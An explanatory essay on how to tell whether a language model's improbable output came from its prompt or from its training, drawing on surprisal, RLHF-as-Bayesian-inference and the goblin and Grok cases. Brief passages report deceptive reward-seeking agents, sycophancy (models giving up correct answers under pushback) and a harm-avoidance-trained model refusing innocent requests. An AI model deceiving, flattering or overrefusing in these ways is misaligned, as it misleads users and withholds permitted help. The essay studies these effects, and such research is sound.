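# Prompt or training? Explaining outputs that a base language model finds improbable

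## The two explanations and how improbability is measured

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. They then usually train it again, on demonstrations, human preferences or rewards, so that it answers questions, writes code or holds a conversation. After this further training, the model sometimes writes things the earlier version would almost never have written. The further training may have favoured such text, or something in the prompt, such as the instructions or the user's question, may have made it likely.

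OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, from GPT-5.1 onwards, the models behind ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, in phrases such as "little goblin". A goblin in an answer about a software bug had two possible explanations. Perhaps it came from the hidden instructions for "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose at the time, which asked for playful language. Or perhaps OpenAI's training had rewarded goblins, and the model would have written one under other instructions too. Both explanations were partly right. The Nerdy instructions explained some of the goblins, but a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had also favoured creature metaphors, and the habit had spread to answers written without those instructions.

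### Tokens and the probability of a text

A language model works with tokens, which are pieces of text, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, after the unfinished sentence "I wrote a", a model should give a high probability to "letter" or "book" and a low one to "waffle" (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability if the same passage appeared again. To write, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

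A base model is a language model that has been trained only on a large text corpus. A trained model is the same model after further training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. The context is everything the model receives before its output begins: the system message (the developer's standing instructions), the user's prompt, any examples, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents fetched by a search tool.

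The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For an output y of n tokens in a context c,

P(y | c) = p(y₁ | c) × p(y₂ | c, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the three together have probability 1/64. Each probability is conditional on all the preceding text, so multiplying them does not assume that the tokens are independent. A sentence's probability therefore depends on both the model and the context, and changing either can change it enormously.

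### Surprisal, and what counts as surprising

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms. The surprisal of an output is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, and its unit is the bit:

S(y | c) = −log₂ P(y | c)

Each extra bit of surprisal halves the probability. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1024 has 10. Surprisals add when probabilities multiply, so three tokens in a row with surprisals of 1, 2 and 3 bits have a total surprisal of 6 bits.

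A text can have a high total surprisal without being strange. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary prose averages 2 bits of surprisal per token under a base model. An ordinary text of 200 tokens then has a total of 400 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, or roughly 4 in 10¹²¹. Any other ordinary text of the same length would have a similarly small probability, because an immense number of such texts share the total probability.

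*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the point with a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, yet seeing it would astonish most people. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but so many sequences have roughly this mix that one of them nearly always turns up.

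Language models behave in a similar way. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that when a model generates a long text, the surprisal per token settles close to the average entropy of the model's token distributions. (Entropy here is the surprisal to expect at the next step, given the probabilities the model has just computed.) They checked this on two open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and the surprisal of self-generated text stayed near the predicted value throughout. So there is a usual cost for text of a given length in a given context, and the informative quantity is the distance above it:

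excess surprisal = S(y | c) − usual surprisal of text of that length in c

An invented example will serve from here on. A trained model has written a sentence of 20 tokens. An analyst scores the sentence under the base model in a neutral context, meaning a reference context that the analyst has chosen to measure the effect of the actual context against, and it costs 80 bits. Ordinary text of 20 tokens would cost about 40 bits there. The excess is 40 bits, which makes the sentence about a trillion times less probable than a typical sentence of the same length. (The typical sentence itself has a probability of only about one in a trillion.)

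Whether 40 bits of excess could be an accident of sampling depends on how widely surprisal normally varies. Suppose, again as an invented figure, that a single token's surprisal typically differs from its expected value by 2 bits. These deviations partly cancel, so the typical deviation over 20 tokens is 2 × √20, or about 9 bits, and the sentence's excess is about four and a half times that. Mudireddy and colleagues adapt a general bound, Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1 in 20 texts sampled from the base model would deviate this far in either direction. The bound is crude, and the true share is probably far lower. Still, the relevant probability is that of an excess this large, which is far higher than 2⁻⁸⁰. How the analyst found the sentence also matters, because someone who picks the strangest of a million outputs should expect a large excess.

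The usual surprisal also varies with the text being measured. When Mudireddy and colleagues scored an article from *Harper's Magazine* under Llama 3.1 8B, its surprisal exceeded the model's own entropy by several times the normal scatter. Good human prose can thus be improbable compared with what the model itself would write. By contrast, the model had evidently memorised an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, and the model's entropy on it averaged only 0.11 bits a token. A sentence will therefore show a larger excess when the baseline is the base model's own samples than when it is published prose, and a report of excess surprisal is hard to interpret unless it names the comparison text.

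Length also matters, because small increases in surprisal add up. An extra tenth of a bit per token comes to 2 bits over 20 tokens, which no one would notice, but 500 bits over 5,000. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a similar effect in agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a long series of actions such as terminal commands. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The trained agent's single actions remained plausible under the base model, with an average negative log-likelihood (surprisal under another choice of logarithm) of 12.20, against 10.25 for the base model's own actions. Over a whole successful run, however, the trained model assigned a far higher probability to the actions than the base model did.

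The opposite pattern also occurs, where a few tokens account for nearly all the excess. The 80-bit sentence's twenty tokens might each contribute 4 bits, or nineteen might contribute 2 bits each and the remaining one 42. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, token by token on identical text. The two models' predictions were nearly the same at more than 83% of positions with one training method, and at more than 98% with a more conservative one. It therefore makes sense to check which tokens contribute the most bits before asking why. The pattern alone does not settle the cause, though, because an instruction to use one rare word would also produce a single very improbable token.

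### Conditioning and selection

One explanation, conditioning, is a change in an output's probability caused by the context, with the weights unchanged. The other, selection (also called training pressure), is a change caused by training that favoured some outputs over others. Either can be expressed in bits as a log-ratio, which is the difference between the output's log-probabilities under two contexts or two models.

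In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of change with the same text. The probability that the base model Qwen3-14B began its answer to a mathematics problem with "Alright," was 0.04. It rose to 0.58 after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Measured in bits, the opening's improbability fell from about 4.6 to 0.8, a log-ratio of nearly 4 bits. This change is selection, because the problems were the same and only the weights had changed.

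The researchers then started each of the base model's answers with "Alright," and let the model continue, leaving its weights unchanged. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 72% to 87%, about the level of the version trained by reinforcement learning. This is conditioning, because the supplied opening is part of the context for everything that follows. Someone who saw only the careful worked solutions could not have told whether they came from training or conditioning. Wang and colleagues also conclude that a behaviour that appears after training may already have been within the base model's abilities.

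Selection and conditioning can also act on the same output, as they did with the goblins, so it is useful to ask how much each contributed. Of the 40 excess bits in the invented example, the actual prompt might account for 25 and training for the other 15. Such shares need careful interpretation because causes can overlap. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) forced a smaller base model to begin with "Alright" and recovered 35% of the accuracy that reinforcement learning had added on a set of competition problems. They warn against treating such percentages as independent contributions that must sum to the whole. The same caution applies to prompts and training. A prompt may have a large effect only because the model was trained to respond to it, and the share assigned to each then depends on which one the analyst changes first.

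### The inference and its gap

The reasoning at issue is short. The base model would almost never write this, so training must have favoured it.

Respectable research relies on similar reasoning. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) ranks each token that a trained model prefers by its place in the base model's predictions for the next token. A token ranked below third place counts as "shifted", a sign that the later training changed the model's behaviour at that point. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) uses the same cut-off to estimate how often a trained model chooses tokens that would be unlikely under its base model. Both papers give the base model the same preceding text as the trained model, so a difference between the models does point to training.

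The everyday version of the inference drops that safeguard. The 80 bits in the example measure the sentence's improbability under the base model in a neutral context, but the trained model may have written it in a very different one. If the prompt contained the sentence and asked for it to be repeated, its improbability under the base model might well have been only a few bits. Saying that the base model would almost never write the sentence, without specifying a neutral context, extends the measurement to every context, including the one the trained model was given, where no one has measured the probability. The low probability in a neutral context cannot justify that broader claim by itself, because a reward can reweight the base model's probabilities much as a context does, as follows from the derivation in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*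 (2026).

An odd output caused by training does not show which kind of training caused it. Many people attributed the peculiarities of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* later corrected this claim. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data but a different training method.

How to fix an improbable output depends on whether the prompt or training caused it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide", even when a baseball podcast asked it for a player's statistics, as 404 Media reported in *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, reversed it and promised stricter checks on prompt edits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White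 Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). If that account is right, retraining the model would have been wasted effort, and the next model given the same prompt could have gone wrong in the same way.

A prompt edit could only suppress the goblin mentions, not remove their cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. OpenAI therefore instructed Codex, its coding tool, never to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant, as quoted in Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. Retiring the Nerdy personality had not been enough, since GPT-5.5 never had it and still mentioned goblins more often than the previous model.

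## Why a low base-model probability fits both explanations

A prompt or a reward can multiply the base model's probability for an output by an enormous factor. For one common kind of training, this multiplication has the same mathematical form as conditioning on evidence. An analyst who knows only that the base probability was low therefore cannot tell whether a prompt or a reward made the output more likely.

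### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer. They then train the language model to write texts that the reward model scores highly. If only the score mattered, the best strategy would be to write the single highest-scoring text every time, even with a perfect reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this as distribution collapse and cites losses of fluency and diversity in tasks from translation to code generation.

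Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which makes it costly to move away from the base model. Training then aims to maximise

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model's distribution over outputs, π is the trained model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π, π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

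To find the best π, define a target distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for output y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in J makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is fixed and the second is never positive, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, that is, when the trained model's distribution equals π*.

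This has the form of Bayes' rule, under which a new probability is the old one times the likelihood of the evidence, renormalised. The base model supplies the old probability and exp(r(y)/β) acts as the likelihood. To make the match exact, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable, roughly "this output is good", whose probability given y is that exponential. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the reward must be zero or negative. If the reward has a maximum, developers can subtract it from every score to meet this requirement without changing the optimum of training, because the constant cancels in Z. That optimum is then the base model's distribution conditional on the output being good. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak extends the idea to alignment in general, which he describes as conditioning a base model on evidence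 about what people prefer.

These factors can be very large. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of one output relative to another by e¹⁰, which is about 22,000, or 14.4 bits. A reward advantage of about 2.8 would offset the 40 excess bits of the invented 80-bit sentence and make it as probable as an ordinary one. Halving β squares the factor, so an advantage of 1 would multiply the odds by about 485 million.

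Conditioning on an event with a base probability of 1/1,024 makes every output in the event 1,024 times more probable, a gain of 10 bits, and reduces the probability of every other output to zero. The odds between any two outputs in the event don't change.

Suppose, as another invented example, that a base model mentions a goblin in 1 of every 1,024 answers about software bugs. Conditioning on a goblin raises the log probability of each goblin answer by 10 bits. If we instead train the model with a reward of 1 for a goblin, 0 otherwise, and β at 0.1, then at the optimum about 96% of answers contain a goblin, and each goblin answer gains 9.93 bits. The odds of a goblin rise by 14.4 bits, because each answer without one also loses about 4.5. Someone who scored only the goblin answers would have to distinguish a gain of 10 bits from one of 9.93 to tell conditioning from training.

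Filtering is a third way to get the same result, and it needs no special prompt or training. Korbak and colleagues point out that a developer can sample from the base model and discard unacceptable outputs. Discarding every answer without a goblin gives exactly the conditional distribution, but it takes about 1,024 attempts per answer kept. An improbable output may therefore have come from unchanged weights and an ordinary prompt, with the other outputs filtered out.

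### Turning a prompt into a reward

The formula can also be solved for the reward. For any distribution q that gives no probability to outputs the base model could never write, the reward β ln(q(y)/π₀(y)) makes q the optimum. If q is the distribution that the base model produces after some prompt, training can in principle reproduce that prompt's effect without the prompt.

A more concrete construction treats the prompt and its continuation as one long text. The prompt "Mary had a little" then requires the text to begin with those four words. Training can favor such texts by giving the model a reward of λ for each of the four words in its proper place. A text with all four words earns at least λ more than any text that misses one, so its odds against that text rise by a factor of at least exp(λ/β). As λ grows, nearly all the probability moves to texts that begin with the four words. Those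 texts all receive the same reward, so their odds relative to one another stay as they were under the base model, and the trained model's distribution approaches the one that the prompt would have given.

Turning a reward into a prompt is harder. A prompt fixes particular tokens, whereas a reward can depend on any property that someone can score. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes direct conditions, such as "we observe this sequence", from indirect ones, such as "we observe some sequence with these properties". Examples of indirect conditions are that human raters will find a text positive, or that a story never involves violence. No fixed opening is strictly equivalent to either.

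The difference between prompting and training may still be one of degree. If a prompt announces a story without violence, a capable model will usually write one. Prompt tuning narrows the gap further by using gradient descent to find a prefix that produces the desired behaviour while the model's weights stay fixed. But that prefix consists of numerical vectors that need not correspond to any words, so the method has as much in common with training as with prompting. It is also much easier for a prompt to explain a single odd output than to match a reward across every possible output.

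Training also has practical limits, even where the formula allows any shift. For example, a reward for texts that begin with the correct factors of a very large number can't strengthen such a text until the model writes one. The base model gives these texts some probability, but a kind of output with a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ turns up only about once in a trillion attempts. Reinforcement learning may reach such outputs in smaller steps, and demonstrations can supply them directly. Still, an extremely low base probability is, if anything, a reason to ask how the output could have come up in training at all.

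### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

The derivation describes the best possible result of training, which actual training may not reach. Hubinger and colleagues' "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" is that a model after RLHF is still, in effect, a text predictor that applies a particular condition to its original distribution. They consider this "plausible, but uncertain", and worry that RLHF may instead produce an agent that pursues high reward, possibly by deception.

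Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis might be true mainly because RLHF starts from a model they take to be a predictor. If the outcome of training depends heavily on the starting point, much of the predictor should survive. Developers can make this more likely by mixing ordinary text prediction into the later training or by using a KL penalty. Hubinger and colleagues also mention experiments in which larger models earned more reward after RLHF mostly because they had started from a better baseline. The hypothesis would predict this, but they concede that its rivals probably would too.

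They describe two ways a predictor could turn into something else, contrary to the hypothesis. First, a base model needs some way to plan in order to predict text by people who make plans. RLHF for helpfulness might at first make the model predict a very helpful agent, but further training could strip away everything except the agent's planning, which would then drive the model's output directly. Second, RLHF has to store its condition in the weights, whereas a prompt supplies it from outside. A complicated condition might take more to store than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns reward, so training might favour the simpler arrangement.

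Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be impossible to tell which condition the model has learned. "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" could earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour later.

If the hypothesis is true, then for any improbable output there is some condition under which the base model would have written it, though perhaps not one that anybody could type as a prompt. Finding such a condition would not be evidence against training, since training could have built it into the weights. The output probabilities for one prompt cannot refute the hypothesis either, because the reversed formula gives a reward that fits any distribution the base model could in principle produce. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat the hypothesis as a claim about how the trained model generalises, which would have to be tested in new situations.

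Several things keep real training away from the formula:

- The match holds only once training has converged. In a comment on the online version of the chapter by Hubinger and colleagues, a reader suggested that developers use much weaker KL penalties than a faithful Bayesian update would need, as if the model had seen each example 50 times. A reply agreed that the match holds only in the limit and left the speed of convergence to future work. The figure of 50 has an exact meaning in the formula, where dividing β by 50 has the same effect as counting the same evidence 50 times. A weak penalty thus preserves the Bayesian form but makes the model far too confident.
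- Some developers limit the divergence by stopping training early, without an explicit penalty. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the formal result covers this case, though they suspect the practical difference is small.
- The formula refers to whichever model the penalty uses as its reference. If that model has already learned from demonstrations, π₀ is no longer the base model, and the log-ratio against the base model includes the effect of the demonstrations.
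- The network may be unable to represent π* exactly, so training can at best approximate it.

Mode collapse is the most visible departure from the formula, under which two outputs with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as they had under the base model. In practice, models trained by reinforcement learning often converge on one successful way of responding, even when others are just as good. For example, a model trained to avoid harm may refuse innocent requests. A narrow range of outputs does not prove that RLHF was the cause, as the mistaken account of text-davinci-002 showed. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not yet explain why average reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in one set of RLHF experiments.

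### Turning a context into a weight change

Conditioning a model on a context doesn't change its weights, but a change of weights can have the same effect as a context. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from other tokens, and a small network then processes the result, first multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W.

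Let a be the attention layer's result for a token without the context, and a + d its result with the context. The small network then begins by computing W(a + d). Without the context, it would arrive at the same numbers if the matrix were W + M, where

M = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

since M times a equals W d. M has rank 1, which means that it alters how the matrix responds to inputs along only one direction. It is also the smallest change that does the job. Dherin and colleagues extended the result to many blocks and tested it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The outputs with the context and those with altered weights differed by about a millionth.

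The weight change M is a mathematically equivalent description of what happens when a model reads a prompt, and no computer calculates it in the process. M is different for each token, so in general no single fixed change can replace a context exactly, though an approximate one may be good enough. In a one-layer model, again on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues fitted a fixed change to as many as 100 queries, and it came close to the context's effect on queries outside the fitted set. Context distillation, in which developers train a prompt's effect into the weights, aims at a similar replacement in language models. The exact results do not yet cover models trained on language, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) leaves that analysis to future work.

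Evidence from language models comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They compared examples in the prompt with activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, after as many as 128 example answers in the manner of a persona such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. Their model of its behaviour is a sum:

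log-odds of the persona's answer = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Steering acts like changing the model's prior belief in the persona, and the examples act like accumulating evidence. On held-out data, the formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities across five personas.

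Because the terms add, different mixtures can produce the same probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a persona starts 10 bits below even odds. Examples worth 10 bits bring it to even odds, and so does steering worth 6 bits combined with examples worth 4. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the probability with different numbers of examples, because steering shifts the whole curve of probability against number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues' result is at most an analogy for selection, because steering is not training and they studied only two-way choices. It does suggest measuring an output's probability in more than one context.

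### Differences that remain

One obvious way to tell the two explanations apart is to remove the suspected context. If a system message alone caused the goblins, they should disappear without it, whereas a trained habit may persist. Goblins that persist in a neutral context are good evidence for training, but their disappearance is weaker evidence for the prompt, because training can also teach a model a behavior that appears only with a certain kind of prompt. The Nerdy goblins partly fitted that pattern.

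Whether the behaviour appears under other prompts is also evidence, because a system message affects only the conversations that contain it, while changed weights affect every conversation. How far a trained habit spreads depends on what the model learned from its reward, which may not be what the developers intended. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that earns reward when people find its images beautiful. It might learn to depict a more beautiful world, to match the tastes of the particular rater, or to imitate someone who craves the rater's approval. All of these could score equally well in training but lead to different behaviour on new requests.

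Details of the training are more direct evidence. If the developers' reward gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins, as OpenAI found, we know how training could have selected for them. The case for selection is much weaker if no reward or demonstration favoured anything like the output, however low its base-model probability.

A prompted base model and a trained model could produce identical outputs and still work differently inside. Suppose developers reward a model according to a probe, a small program that reads the model's activations and estimates whether its statements are truthful. They then train a second model to copy the first one's outputs, without using the probe. The outputs might become identical, but the first model would probably still score higher on the probe, because its training directly rewarded whatever the probe measures.

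### When improbability counts as evidence

Philosophers of science have debated an inference of the same form. In *The Design Inference* (1998), William Dembski proposed detecting design by elimination. On his account, if no regularity explains an event, and the event fits a suitable pattern and is improbable enough under chance, we should reject chance and accept design. Fitelson, Stephens and Sober objected in their 1999 review, *How Not to Detect Design*, that this procedure leaves out how probable the event would be if design were the cause.

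One of Dembski's own examples illustrates the objection. Nicholas Caputo, a Democratic official in New Jersey, set the ballot order for 41 elections. He claimed to use a fair draw, yet the Democrats came first 40 times. Fair draws would put them first at least 40 times in only about one in 52 billion sets of 41. But any exact sequence of fair draws is improbable, as with the coin flips earlier. The record counts against Caputo because cheating would have made a nearly all-Democratic list likely.

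Fitelson and colleagues therefore compare likelihoods, where the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence. They imagine an urn in which either 10% or 1% of the balls are green. Someone draws ten balls and finds that seven are green. Under the 10% hypothesis, this would happen about once in 114,000 tries (treating each draw as independent). A rule that rejected every hypothesis with such a low likelihood would reject both hypotheses, although one of them must be true. Comparing the likelihoods instead favors the 10% hypothesis, which makes the draw about 7.5 million times more probable than the 1% hypothesis does.

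In the same way, the invented sentence's 40 bits of excess are a good reason to doubt that the base model wrote it in a neutral context. But neither explanation requires that it did, so the excess rules out neither. Choosing between them requires the sentence's probability under each. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the sentence has a surprisal of 45 bits under the base model with the actual prompt, and 60 bits in the neutral context under a model trained with the suspected reward. The evidence then favours the prompt by 15 bits, or about 33,000 to one, even though the base model would almost never write the sentence unprompted. How plausible each explanation was beforehand also matters, and Fitelson and colleagues do not claim that likelihood is all that counts.

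The explanation that training favoured an output gives it no definite probability until someone specifies what training favoured. For example, a reward for playful language and a reward for correct code would lead to very different probabilities of mentioning a goblin. Fitelson and colleagues object to "chance" as a general category for the same reason. It gives the evidence no definite probability, whereas a particular chance process does.

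In his reply, which Metanexus published, Dembski defended elimination as a generalisation of the statistician Ronald Fisher's rejection regions, which are sets of outcomes that count against a hypothesis. That defence could justify rejecting the base model in a neutral context as the source of a sentence, but it would not show whether the prompt or training was responsible. In the second part of *Another Way to Detect Design?*, he also asked whether, once someone has noticed a pattern, the comparison should use the exact outcome or the wider class of outcomes that fit the pattern. The choice can change the answer for language models too. An instruction to be playful might make mentions of goblins much more common while barely raising the probability of one particular sentence about them. An analyst should therefore decide whether to score the exact sentence or any mention of a goblin before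 looking at the numbers, and use the same event for both explanations.

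## First step: establish the context and the base model

When the prompt alone explains an output, the base model would have written it in the same context. An analyst who scores such outputs in a slightly wrong context, or under a slightly wrong model, will overestimate their surprisal on average. The average error is the KL divergence between the right distribution and the wrong one, which is never negative. The estimate for a single output can be too high or too low, but over many outputs these mistakes make prompted text look like the product of training. The analyst should therefore recover each item in this list before scoring anything.

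| What to recover | How a mistake can look like selection |
|---|---|
| System message, including any part hidden from the user | Words that follow from the instructions seem spontaneous |
| Text from a search tool or database | A rare name copied from a document looks like a learned favourite |
| Earlier turns, including the model's own | A repeated phrase counts as a fresh surprise each time |
| Chat-format tokens | The base model continues a different kind of document |
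| Exact base checkpoint | Effects of earlier training count as effects of later training |
| Tokeniser | An unusual division of the text raises its surprisal |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Chance oddities, or one phrase in every answer, look like a habit |

### The full context

Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't see its system message, and the developer may change it without notice. An analyst who saw only the user's question and the answer could not have known that the Nerdy instructions asked for playful language. A later section covers cases where companies suspected their own system prompts of causing odd outputs.

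Retrieved text can have an even larger effect. *In-Context Alignment* (2023) describes a way to chat with the base version of Llama 2, which had no chat training. For each new question, a search program picks the most relevant examples from 9,716 questions with answers. Up to 3,000 tokens of these examples go before the question, leaving 1,000 tokens for the reply. Someone who saw only the question and a helpful reply might infer that the model had been through chat training. Because the examples change with each question, the analyst needs a record of those used for the particular reply. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the example answers, so some features of the reply could come from that model's training.

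The position of text in the context matters as well as its wording. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who may be wrong. They gave 13 open models multiple-choice questions and told them "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong option. When this sentence came before the question, the trained models adopted the wrong answer on 12–52% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. When the sentence came as a reply to the model's own answer, they adopted the wrong answer on 61–100%. An analyst who leaves out the model's first answer and merges the rest into one prompt could therefore badly underestimate the effect of the context.

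Once a model has used a word, that word also becomes more likely to appear again. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first "goblin" in a conversation has a surprisal of 12 bits and each later one has 3. Five goblins then total 24 bits when scored in sequence, but 60 bits if the analyst scores each answer as if it were the first. Reasoning that a model writes before its final answer has the same effect, so anyone who scores only the final answer should count the reasoning as context, although some developers hide it.

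Programs for detecting machine-written text can make a similar mistake. One possible method treats low surprisal as a sign of a machine, since good human prose often has higher surprisal under a language model than the model's own text does. But a teacher who checks an essay this way seldom has the prompt. Given its actual prompt, the invented 80-bit sentence has a surprisal of only 45 bits, so it would look like normal machine output. Without the prompt, the detector might label it human, because text written for an odd request seems odd to anyone who hasn't read the request. An analyst who knows that a machine wrote the sentence but hasn't seen the prompt would make the corresponding error of attributing the extra bits to training.

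### The chat format

Trained models receive a conversation in a fixed layout, called a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists the layouts of five open models. Some use special tokens, one uses square brackets, and another labels the turns "User" and "Assistant". The paper's method checks answers as the model writes them, and the wrong role markers can make the method reject sound text or miss faults.

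A prompt's layout can change a model's behaviour even when the content stays the same. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), a chat template lowered the accuracy of all six models tested on a sample of 200 mathematics questions.

For a base model there may be no correct layout. If its training text contained few or none of the special tokens, part of the surprisal it assigns after them comes from their unfamiliarity. If the analyst removes the tokens, the base model and the trained model no longer receive the same context. The base model may also stop doing the task. Yao and colleagues had to exclude the OLMo-2 base model from their two-turn test because it no longer answered with a letter. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found that base models often invented further questions instead of responding to the user, and filtered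 out those outputs.

Scoring the base model in both layouts is a reasonable precaution. Yao and colleagues scored every model this way and found that the template neither created nor removed the behaviours they studied, although it accounted for some of the extra confidence of two trained models. An excess that disappears in one layout is probably an effect of formatting.

### The tokeniser and the sampling settings

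A tokeniser divides text into tokens. The same word can often be divided in several ways, for example into "goblin" or into "gob" and "lin", and the model gives each division its own probability. The probability of the text is the sum over all of them, but an analyst normally scores only one, which works well if it is the division the model would use. A stray space at the end of a prompt can prevent this, because many tokenisers attach the space to the word that follows. The next word then has to begin in a way the model rarely saw in training, which raises its surprisal even if the word itself is predictable.

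When two models have different tokenisers, their surprisals per token aren't comparable, since one may split a sentence into 20 tokens and the other into 26. The analyst can instead compare the total surprisal of the whole text, or the bits per character.

Temperature controls how random sampling is. At temperature T, the program raises the odds between any two tokens to the power 1/T. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while a temperature of 2 shrinks odds of 1,024 to 1 against a strange word to 32 to 1. A long answer may then contain several such words, and an analyst who assumes a temperature of 1 will find many more of them than expected, even though neither the prompt nor training caused the excess.

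Low temperatures can make frequency counts misleading. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token. If the base model begins 40% of its answers with "Certainly" at temperature 1, and every other opening is rarer, then it will begin all its answers that way at temperature 0. This rise from 40% to 100% looks like a trained habit, but the change in temperature is enough to produce it.

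Some programs also discard all but the most probable tokens before sampling. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, and may push the model towards rare synonyms. If the settings are unknown, the analyst can at least check whether the excess remains at several plausible temperatures.

### Which checkpoint is the base model?

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. The obvious reference is the last checkpoint before any training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards. Many developers now end next-token training with mid-training, a phase that uses a smaller, more selective mixture of text and may include questions with model answers. Checkpoints from before and after this phase could both be called the base model.

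The choice of base checkpoint can matter more than all the later training. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 series of open models. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict that they had written on its behalf. A user then either contradicted the verdict or made a neutral remark, and they compared how often the model switched sides. For OLMo-3 7B, contradiction raised the switching rate by 0.24 at the end of the first phase of training and by 0.59 two thousand steps into mid-training, after instruction data had entered the mixture. Later training changed this effect by about 0.15 or less, reducing it in one version of the model and increasing it in another. An analyst who used the earlier checkpoint as the base model would wrongly attribute the increase from early mid-training to the later stages.

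For SmolLM3, a small open model, the choice of reference reverses the apparent effect of training on demonstrations. Yang and colleagues challenged models' answers to mathematical and medical questions and measured how often the models abandoned a correct answer. SmolLM3's rate was 65.9% for the base model, 24.5% after mid-training and 53.4% after training on demonstrations. The demonstrations seem to have made the model less sycophantic than the base model, but they more than doubled the rate measured after mid-training.

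Even with the right checkpoint, it may be unclear what the model was trained on. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. Suspected contamination of the Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models made many early studies of reinforcement learning hard to interpret, because nobody could prove why the models behaved as they did. The "Alright," experiment described earlier also used a Qwen 3 base model and a standard set of mathematics problems, so the same doubt may apply to it.

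The base checkpoint isn't public for many commercial models. An analyst can substitute an open base model, but every difference between the two in training data, date and size will tend to add surprisal.

### Probability without a context

"Unconditional probability" has no single meaning for a language model, so an analyst can't avoid these difficulties by measuring the output's probability with no context.

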